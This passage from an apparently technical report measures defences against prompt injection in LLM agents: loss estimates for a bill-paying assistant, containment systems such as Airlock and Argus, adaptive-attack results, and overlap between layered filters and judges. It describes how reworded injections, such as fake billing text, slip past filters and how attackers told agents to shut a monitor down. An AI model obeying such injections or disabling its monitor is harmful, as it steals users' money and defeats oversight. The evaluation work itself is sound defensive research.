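- The bank recovers 20% of the stolen money on average.

The probability of a theft in a given month is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. The average loss is this probability times 0.8 times the amount the attacker can take.

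| Payment cap | User notices after | Most the attacker can take | Average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | $8,000 | $609 |
| $300 per payment, unlimited payments | 3 days | $8,000 | $609 |
| $300 per day | 3 days | $900 | $69 |
| $300 per day | 1 day | $300 | $23 |

The attack is equally likely to succeed in every row, so the attack success rate would show no difference. The cap on single payments achieves nothing here because the attacker can empty the account with 27 payments. With a daily cap, the loss depends on how quickly the user notices, whereas without one the money is already gone after a day. The daily cap would also stop the assistant from paying a $1,200 rent bill, and this drawback has to be weighed against the smaller losses.

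Multiplying the average of each factor can understate the expected loss when the factors rise together. For example, an attacker might wait until payday, when the account holds the most money. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an attack made harmful actions more likely, reduced the chance of recovery and widened the agent's reach at the same time. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775.

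### When the attacker chooses the worst case

The average also depends on a probability that the attacker can change. If an injection works once in 10,000 attempts, the attacker can rewrite it or send it more often. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest considering a range of possible attacks and planning for the worst one that an attacker has the resources to carry out.

They also recommend expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If thefts from the assistant without a cap happened in only one month in 1,000, the average monthly loss would be $6.40. The 99th-percentile loss would be zero, because 99.9% of months would have no theft. But a tenth of the worst 1% of months would have thefts, with an average loss of $6,400, so the expected shortfall would be $640. The $300 daily cap with a three-day delay would reduce this to $72.

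In the simulation, more human review and better ways to reverse mistakes brought the 99th-percentile loss below a limit of $2,500. Expected shortfall stayed above the limit because a few irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000, still got through. Review alone left a 0.066% chance of such a transfer per session, or about 660 a year for a service with a million annual sessions.

Unlike expected shortfall, a hard limit on losses does not depend on an assumed probability. With the daily cap, the attacker can take at most $900 however well the injection is written, as long as the cap works and the user notices within three days. This maximum is probably more useful than the average loss for a user facing a capable attacker. However, it does not show how often thefts happen, and some harms, such as the disclosure of private emails, have no obvious maximum.

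Even with a limit on each user's losses, the company that provides the assistant can face a much larger total loss. If one injection worked on 10,000 users at once, losses could reach $9 million with the limit in place. Averages across users would not show this risk, because assistants built on the same model can all fail together.

### Faults that spread between agents

When several agents share data, stopping the one that made a mistake may come too late. If one agent saves a false account number in shared notes, another can pay the wrong person without reading the original injection.

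Airlock, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, records which data each agent reads. After an alert, it traces the faulty data forward to every agent that used it. It can then apply a full quarantine, which pauses all the affected agents and holds their outputs, or a selective cut, which blocks only the routes by which faulty data could reach actions that the operator has marked as protected, such as device commands.

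Zhan and colleagues compared these with simpler responses in 54 runs of multi-agent workflows. The last column shows the median share of healthy, at-risk work that each response prevented from finishing or forced the agents to redo.

| Response | Runs with no harmful protected action after the alert | Unaffected work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 0% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 of 54 | 0% |
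| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 1% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 35% |
| Stop all downstream tasks | 54 of 54 | 62% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 17% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 54 of 54 | 0% |

Acting only on the source stopped little unaffected work but usually failed to prevent harm. The broad responses prevented harm but stopped a third or more of the unaffected work. In ten further runs where the fault spread very quickly, full quarantine stopped 46% of the unaffected work and the selective cut stopped none.

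Another option is to return to an earlier checkpoint and start again. In 18 runs with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, this prevented further harm but saved only 16% of the unaffected work from being redone. The reruns also repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which for the bill-paying assistant could mean paying some bills twice.

The selective cut's score of zero depends on what the operator chose to protect. In a smart-home test with a late alert, the cut stopped every further wrong lamp command, but the assistant still gave about 33 answers based on bad data because the operator had not marked answers as protected. Full quarantine prevented all of those answers by pausing the assistant.

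### How much harm comes before the alert

After Airlock received an alert, its selective cut took a median of 0.18 seconds to reach confirmed containment in the main tests, and 90% of cases took no more than 0.55 seconds. These times leave out the wait for the alert, which the experimenters triggered themselves.

The wait before an alert can matter much more than the response time. In the smart-home test, the late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. In a typical run without containment, seven wrong lamp commands had gone through by then, and 13 more followed. Airlock stopped all the later commands, so the run was counted as having no harmful actions after the alert. Time to containment should therefore have at least two parts: the time from the first harmful effect to the alert, and the time from the alert until the response takes effect.

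The tests also assumed that the alert correctly identified the source of the fault and that no agent was trying to evade Airlock. A missed injection might produce no alert. Even with a correct alert, the response can fail if the records arrive late. When Zhan and colleagues overloaded the system with a 63-agent workflow, records were processed 52 to 91 seconds late with 63 sites. Harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of the 22 overload runs.

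*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* uses a stricter convention, counting a late alarm as a successful attack. The smart-home run with seven wrong commands would be a failure under that convention. The paper's defence, Argus, monitors an agent's programs from within the operating system. The paper's benchmark identifies each successful attack by looking for a particular file or network event that the attack would produce.

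Argus tries to avoid late alarms by holding risky operations, such as sending data or deleting existing files, until it has checked them. If it rejects one, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. The benchmark has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. Each ran five times per model, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

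| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus | False-alarm rate | Tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

Argus reduced the attack success rate for every model, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2. Stopping a single program instead of the whole task seems to limit the disruption from false alarms. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs, but the share of completed tasks fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

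The number of alarms was also a poor guide to harm in 15 scenarios where the attacker told the agent to shut Argus down. With GLM-5.2, Argus detected only nine of these attempts, but none of them disabled it. The ASR is also the same whether an alarm comes a second or an hour late, and whether a leak is small or large.

### Which measures have been tested

Experimenters have measured harmful actions, response times and unaffected work in running systems, though mostly with planned faults in test environments. The weights in *Bounded Agents* and the expected-harm formula are still proposals. Muruaga presents the example weights as illustrative and has no data from real deployments. Nagaraj and Lee also chose their numbers for illustration, and say that estimating them from real deployments is an unsolved problem.

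A tester could check the weights for one agent by making it carry out the attacker's tool calls in a test environment. For each resource, the tester would record the money moved, the private records exposed and the time needed to restore the original state. If attacks on resources with higher weights didn't usually cause greater losses, the weights would need to change. The test would also give the operator figures that don't depend on any weights, such as the most money that left the account before the cap took effect.

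## Testing layers against an attacker who adapts

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from attacks that the tester wrote beforehand and never changed. Someone trying to steal from users of the bill-paying assistant can reword a failed email, send it again and keep whatever works. A test that leaves this out usually makes a layer look more protective than it is.

### Fixed and revised attacks on the same defences

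*AutoDojo* measures the effect of revising injections. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives known injections and the number of user tasks each one hijacked. It then writes a new injection, and repeats this six times for each attacker goal. It has information about the general kinds of defence that exist, but not about which one is in use. The table compares the best new injections with AgentDojo's standard attack text on an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

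| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter that rewrites tool outputs | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Planned tool calls, with a language model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A tester using only the fixed attack would have ranked PIGuard first of the four. Filters like PIGuard detect text that reads as an order to the model, but the revised injections often aren't worded that way. In one run, the injection looked like ordinary billing information. PIGuard passed the bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

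Revision doesn't always help the attacker. With no defence, the revised attacks had an ASR of 52.4%, compared with about 59% for the fixed attack, partly because AutoDojo requires each new injection to differ from the ones it started with. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so a tester should run both and report the higher figure.

The user's task also affects how often attacks succeed. PIGuard's ASR under revised attacks was 17.3% when the user's request specified the whole action and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said. The second figure covers only 24 attack cases from four user tasks, but it suggests that a test made up of precise requests will overstate how well a filter works.

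### Twelve published defences

The AutoDojo and BrowseSafe++ papers both cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as a reason for testing this way. In that study, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop users from extracting harmful content. For each defence, the researchers used whichever of four methods they expected to work best: following the model's gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, having a language model search for better wordings, or asking people to try.

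Most of the twelve fell to attacks with success rates above 90%. The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the outside text or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% |
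| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's tool calls in two runs | 76–95% |

With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the ASR had been as low as 1% for the two prompting methods, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

People did even better than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined attempts of hundreds of people with one search program, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a later large public competition. Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

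The study is a limited guide to buying a defence. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is safer than the others. They aimed to learn whether each defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. None of the twelve defences was a containment system like CaMeL or Progent.

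### What a test has to state

The ASR against ProtectAI's filter was 7.2% with the fixed attack, 15.4% after AutoDojo's six revisions and over 90% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The agents ran on different models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a vendor could cite either of the last two results and describe the filter as "tested against adaptive attacks". A reader needs five details to know what that phrase means.

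- **Knowledge** is what the attacker knows about the defence at the start. Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% with full knowledge of the method and its code.

- **Feedback** is what the attacker learns from each attempt. It might be only whether the money arrived, or it might include the filter's score. More feedback doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. When AutoDojo's attacker also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it wrote injections that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent.

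- **Attempts** are the number of tries the attacker gets. A test should separate tries on a copy of the agent from tries on the victim. Someone attacking the bill-paying assistant could set up an account of their own, test hundreds of emails on it in private and send only the best one to the victim.

- **Computing budget** covers the work done to produce the attacks, such as training a model to write them. AutoDojo includes two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Both did better against nearly every defence with their full published training than with a budget equal to AutoDojo's six rounds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day.

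- **The success check** determines which attempts count. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, since automated judges can themselves be fooled. Small errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, it will report 27% of cases as broken after 64 attempts even if no attack worked.

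### First attempts and revised attempts in BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* shows how much a large number of attempts can matter. The benchmark consists of web pages containing injections, most of which its developers found on real websites. They tested seven agents on 1,024 cases each. Each case has a user's task, a page and an attacker's goal, such as changing the agent's answer or sending a message.

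The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, one language model reviews the agent's run to work out why, and another revises the injection. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches 64 attempts. A check set before the first attempt determines whether the attacker achieved the goal. The last two columns separate goals that only affect the agent's answer from those that change something outside it.

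| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Answer goals, within 64 | Change goals, within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
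| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Results on the first attempt poorly predicted results after repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 resisted more first attempts than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but after 64 attempts, attackers had succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 resisted almost as many first attempts as GPT-5.5 but ended up the most vulnerable of the seven models.

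The increase partly reflects a weak starting point. The original injections were not written for these agents or, in most cases, for these exact tasks, so a determined attacker's first attempt would probably do better. The attacker in the test could also review the agent's run, which a stranger normally could not do. However, an attacker with a private copy of the agent might see much of the same information.

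For the bill-paying assistant, the last column matters most, since theft requires a change to the account.

### Success within k attempts

Success within k attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of the first k attempts works. If every attempt had the same probability p of success and attempts were independent, the share would follow the same kind of formula as the share of tasks stopped by false alarms:

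1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table checks this formula against measured results from BrowseSafe++ and two sets of figures from Anthropic. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises results for Claude Mythos Preview on the ART benchmark.

| Model | First attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
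|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, BrowseSafe++ | 4.00% | 8 | 28% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, BrowseSafe++ | 4.00% | 64 | 93% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, ART | 0.6% | 100 | 45% | 4.8% |

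The formula overestimates some results and underestimates others. It comes close only for Flash-Lite at 64 attempts, and its miss at eight attempts shows that this match is a coincidence.

The formula gives too high a figure when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half the cases and no chance in the other half. The average is 5%, for which the formula predicts a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because attacks never succeed in the second half. This probably explains most of the gap for Mythos Preview, whose few failures seem to have come from a small number of scenarios.

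The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns, because later attempts are then better than the first. An exact version allows for both effects:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here, pⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. BrowseSafe++ lets us estimate pⱼ for Flash-Lite protected by a filter. The first attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time. The cumulative success rates at 8, 16 and 64 attempts imply an average of about 12% per attempt for attempts 2 to 8, 3.3% for attempts 9 to 16 and 1.3% for attempts 17 to 64. Revising the attack helped a great deal at first, but the cases that remained after that were mainly difficult ones.

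A tester therefore has to measure the curve at several points, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and can't safely extrapolate beyond the last one. The curve also depends on how the test counts success. BrowseSafe++ counts a case as broken if any attempt works. AutoDojo reports how often its best injection works across many users' tasks. Under that measure, going from two rounds of revision to twelve raised the ASR against PIGuard only from 26.0% to 30.8%.

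Most tests also ignore what the defender could do between attempts. If an alarm led the operator to block the sender, an attacker might get only one or two tries at a particular user. Blocking would be worth testing, although it wouldn't stop someone who had already perfected the email on a private copy of the agent.

### What a filter adds as attempts increase

BrowseSafe++ also repeated the Flash-Lite test with its own filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of the agent. When the filter flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked. The attacker started again and adapted to the protected agent, using the same 1,024 cases and search method.

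| Measure | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| ASR, within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| ASR, within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| ASR for goals that change something, within 64 | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Unattacked tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter cut the attack success rate by about two thirds when the attacker had one attempt, by a quarter with eight attempts and by a tenth with 64. A claim that a filter "reduces attacks by 66%" therefore means little without the number of attempts. The filter leaves the same amount of work unfinished however many times the attacker tries.

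A filter's detection rate on the original attacks is an even worse predictor of the final result. This filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages it had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though it blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

### Whether fixed rules resist adaptation better

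Progent's rules apply to tool calls rather than wording, so rewording an attack should help an attacker less than it does against a filter. In June 2026, LaunchSafe Research tested this in *Adaptive Evaluation*, using Progent on three of AgentDojo's environments. The company is building its own products on the same principle.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote Progent's rules. Progent reduced the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an attack by hand to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

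This result doesn't show that adaptation is useless against Progent. The averages correspond to 17 successful attacks in 480 runs with the standard text and 13 in 480 with the handmade one. Attacks succeeded in only two environments. With the handmade text, the success rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2% in Slack but rose from 1.9% to 3.7% in banking. The three repeats gave similar totals, but they reused the same eight user tasks per environment.

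The handmade attack was also weak by the standards of the other tests. The researchers designed a single template with Progent in mind but did not revise it after failures. They suggest that making it sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not check this by running the template on the agent without Progent. That test would have helped show whether the attack was poor or the defence was good. Progent also lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

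AutoDojo provides a better comparison because it uses the same search against both kinds of defence. On GPT-4o-mini, its revised attacks had an ASR of 7.7% against Progent, roughly half that against ProtectAI's filter and about a quarter of that against PIGuard. For the same attack on Qwen3-235B, *ROPE* (2026) reports an ASR of 11.4% for Progent and 33.0% for PIGuard. The result for DRIFT also fits the explanation, since DRIFT includes a language model that judges instructions, and revising the attacks more than doubled its ASR.

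Two things weaken the case for fixed rules. First, the attacker in AutoDojo practised against a version of Progent that used a different model to write its rules than the version in the final test, so 7.7% is probably too low. Second, the attacker could change an injection's wording but not its goal. As with CaMeL, an attacker who knew the rules would look for harm they allow, such as a changed account number. A thorough test of containment should let the attacker choose among several harmful goals as well as many wordings.

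Rules can also resist attacks by stopping most of the agent's work. On the longer tasks in AgentDyn, AutoDojo was relatively ineffective against Progent, but the agent completed fewer than 7% of tasks with either model even when it wasn't under attack. The evidence so far supports only the claim that rewording an attack helps less against fixed rules than against filters. It doesn't show that the rules would withstand an attacker who plans around them.

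### Developers' results with and without safeguards

Some AI developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful cards give the ASR for several numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards outside the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does this for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The ASR for a single attempt was 17.8% without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

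Comparing the two results at 200 attempts separates the effect of the added layers from that of the model. The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successes, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. The percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included only 14 scenarios, in which case the whole difference would come from three of them.

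The same model had an ASR of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so an operator should look for results from an agent with similar tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those typed directly into the chat. An average of the two would understate the risk to an agent, which is another reason to separate figures by setting.

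The figures by number of attempts for Google's Gemini models come from a competitor. The card for Mythos Preview compares 14 models on ART, and the most vulnerable Gemini model had an ASR of 75.6% within 100 attempts, against 4.8% for Mythos Preview. An operator would want someone who sells neither model to repeat the comparison.

Newer models resist more attacks on their own, which leaves fewer for outside layers to stop. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, released in July 2026. In browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, this supports a success rate below about 2.3% for attacks of that kind. When no attack succeeds without a filter, as in AgentDojo's workspace environment, the test can't show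 any benefit from adding one. Measuring that benefit would take stronger attacks or a more vulnerable model.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean different things depending on how the developer counts attempts. In a post about its Claude for Chrome extension, Anthropic describes an attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment, but calculates ASR as a percentage of all the attacks the model encountered. An ASR of 1% could then mean that one attempt succeeded in every environment, or that every attempt succeeded in one environment out of 100. Digital Applied (2026) lists 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is also a share of attempts, it averages 0.8 successes per scenario, and the attacker could have broken anywhere from very few scenarios to most of them.

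The Chrome test does have a good design for comparing layers. Anthropic tested four models in three conditions: alone, with the old safeguards, and with improved safeguards. Comparing conditions for one model shows what the safeguards add, and comparing models in one condition shows what better training adds. For the first comparison to be fair, the attacker has to adapt separately to each condition, as in the BrowseSafe++ test. If the tester replays attacks developed against the unprotected model, the attack set is fixed again and the safeguards will look better than they are.

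## Measuring whether layers miss the same attacks

Developers usually add a second layer of defence in the hope that it will catch attacks the first one misses. The second layer helps less if both tend to miss the same attacks, and a tester can't work out how much their misses overlap from their separate miss rates.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose a filter for the bill-paying assistant misses 20% of injections and a check on its payments misses 10%. If the check does equally well on the attacks that got past the filter, it will miss 10% of that 20%, so 2% of attacks will get past both. The share of attacks that every layer misses is the joint miss rate. For n layers whose misses are independent:

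joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This product shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual advice to deploy "multiple independent controls at different layers", but putting controls at different layers does not make them independent.

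Even when layers are independent, their miss rates can be multiplied only if they all refer to the same kind of attack. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers accident prevention at the Large Hadron Collider, restricts the multiplication to one triggering event and one harmful outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses invented rates to show why. A model, an input filter and an output filter miss 40%, 30% and 50% of injections typed by the user, so 6% get past all three. The model misses 80% of injections in retrieved documents. The input filter barely helps because it doesn't read those documents, and 42% of the injections get past all three layers.

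*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies its four layers' estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% to get a combined miss rate of 0.045%. Its pessimistic estimate, which allows for correlated failures, is 8.2%. The combined rate can't be that high with those inputs, because an attack that gets past all four layers must get past the strongest one, which misses only 5%. That 5% is the estimated share of attacks that human reviewers miss in flagged cases. If reviewers see only what the other three layers flag, they can't catch attacks that all three miss, and multiplying those three miss rates gives 0.9%.

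### The joint miss rate and φ

To measure the overlap between two layers, a tester runs both on the same attacks and gives each layer a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. The correlation between the two lists of scores is called φ (phi). It is zero when the layers miss the same attacks as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

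joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definition of correlation. If the tester multiplies the two scores for each attack, the product is 1 only when both layers miss it, so the average product is the joint miss rate. That average equals p₁·p₂ plus the covariance of the scores. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score with average p is √(p(1 − p)).

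For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, the formula gives:

| φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

A φ of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of attacks that get through both layers, compared with independent misses. The second layer still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.7%.

Unlike overlap in missed attacks, overlap in false alarms helps when any layer can stop a task, because fewer harmless tasks are stopped. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that positive correlation makes it more likely that all layers fail together but less likely that at least one fails. Because the tool scanners often flagged the same harmless repositories, together they flagged fewer of these repositories than independent scanners would have.

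Without φ, the separate miss rates p₁ and p₂ give only a range for the joint miss rate. It is at most the smaller of the two, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is higher. For the assistant's filter and payment check, the range is 0% to 10%.

φ has limits too. It can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

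If one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, φ can't exceed about 0.10. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it to the stronger one stops no more attacks. Between two layers with equal miss rates, the same φ would mean only a minor overlap. When comparing pairs with different miss rates, a tester should therefore also report φ divided by its maximum.

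### Attack difficulty as a common cause

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if they share no code, training data or model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee, in which each input has its own chance of causing a failure. Suppose layer 1 misses attack x with probability m₁(x) and layer 2 with probability m₂(x). Even if chance affects the two layers separately on every attack, the joint miss rate is the average of m₁(x)·m₂(x), which equals:

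p₁·p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. For example, suppose a fifth of attacks are hard. Each layer misses half of these, independently of the other, and catches everything else, so each has a miss rate of 10%. Both layers miss a quarter of the hard attacks, so the joint miss rate is 5%, five times the 1% product of their individual miss rates, and φ is 0.44. If the attacks that are hard for one layer were easy for the other, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than independent layers.

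Layers can also share a particular weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two examples: two models from the same family that are fooled by the same input, and two filters that can't read Telugu written in another alphabet. The evidence on whether injection filters share weaknesses is mixed. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the errors of several detectors and found the most misses in one category of well-hidden attacks. But the detectors also had their own weaknesses, and some missed attacks inside long structured texts.

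φ doesn't distinguish between these causes. A tester who only wants to know how many attacks get past two layers doesn't need to, but the cause matters when choosing a replacement. If certain attacks are hard for every language model, switching to a different model probably won't help much.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured overlap between layers that check an agent's proposed actions. It used 1,119 written examples of actions, such as shell commands. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 call for a warning. The miss rates cover only the 560 that should be blocked.

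One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. In the results below, sending an action for review counts as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | φ |
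|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |

Opus was about five times as likely to miss a dangerous action that Haiku had missed as one that the rules had missed. The rules missed 75 dangerous actions, and Opus missed 7 of those (9%), which is close to its overall miss rate. Haiku missed 59, and Opus missed 29 of those (49%).

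The overlap was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge.

This doesn't prove that rules and judges miss attacks independently. The first pair had only seven joint misses, so the 95% interval for its joint miss rate is wide, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the four rule-and-judge pairs passed Yang's main test for independence. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected that test because two judges whose misses clearly overlapped also passed it.

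The choice of examples also favoured the rules. The examples came from three collections, and Yang's project had used the two largest to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two, but 53% in the third, which covers cloud services and similar areas. Within any one collection, the results are too uncertain to distinguish reliably between the two kinds of pair.

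Yang also tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team. The rules missed 77% of these and the judges missed 60–73%. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with each other, but the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Using a different kind of layer seems to help less when most attacks are hard for every layer.

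### Judges from different companies

Yang found little benefit from using judges from different companies. A DeepSeek judge, tested on two of the three collections, made mistakes that overlapped significantly with those of each of the other four judges. The overlap was about as large as that between the Claude models.

Studies of panels that vote on an answer have similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

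effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average φ)

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels in online shops, calculated about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using different families reduced the overlap but left most of it.

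These panels are evidence that using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. However, the panels were not looking for attacks, and they decided by majority vote, whereas any layer in a stack of defences can block an action.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare overlap between stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the measured joint miss rate. Each imaginary layer has the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For k layers, this is the kth root of their product. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is:

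n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean of the miss rates is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The result is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1, so the pair performs almost exactly like two independent layers. For Haiku and Opus, the result is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the second judge therefore provides about a third of the benefit it would provide if the two were independent.

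Complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest individual miss rate, so the floor is:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The lowest possible score for a pair of layers is 1 when their miss rates are equal, and it rises as the rates diverge. Yang tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If this list missed everything Opus missed, the pair would still score about 1.87. The list's actual scores with the judges, from 1.91 to 1.97, are close to the score for two independent layers, but also close to what complete overlap would produce.

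The table shows several stacks, again counting review as a catch.

| Stack | Joint misses of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
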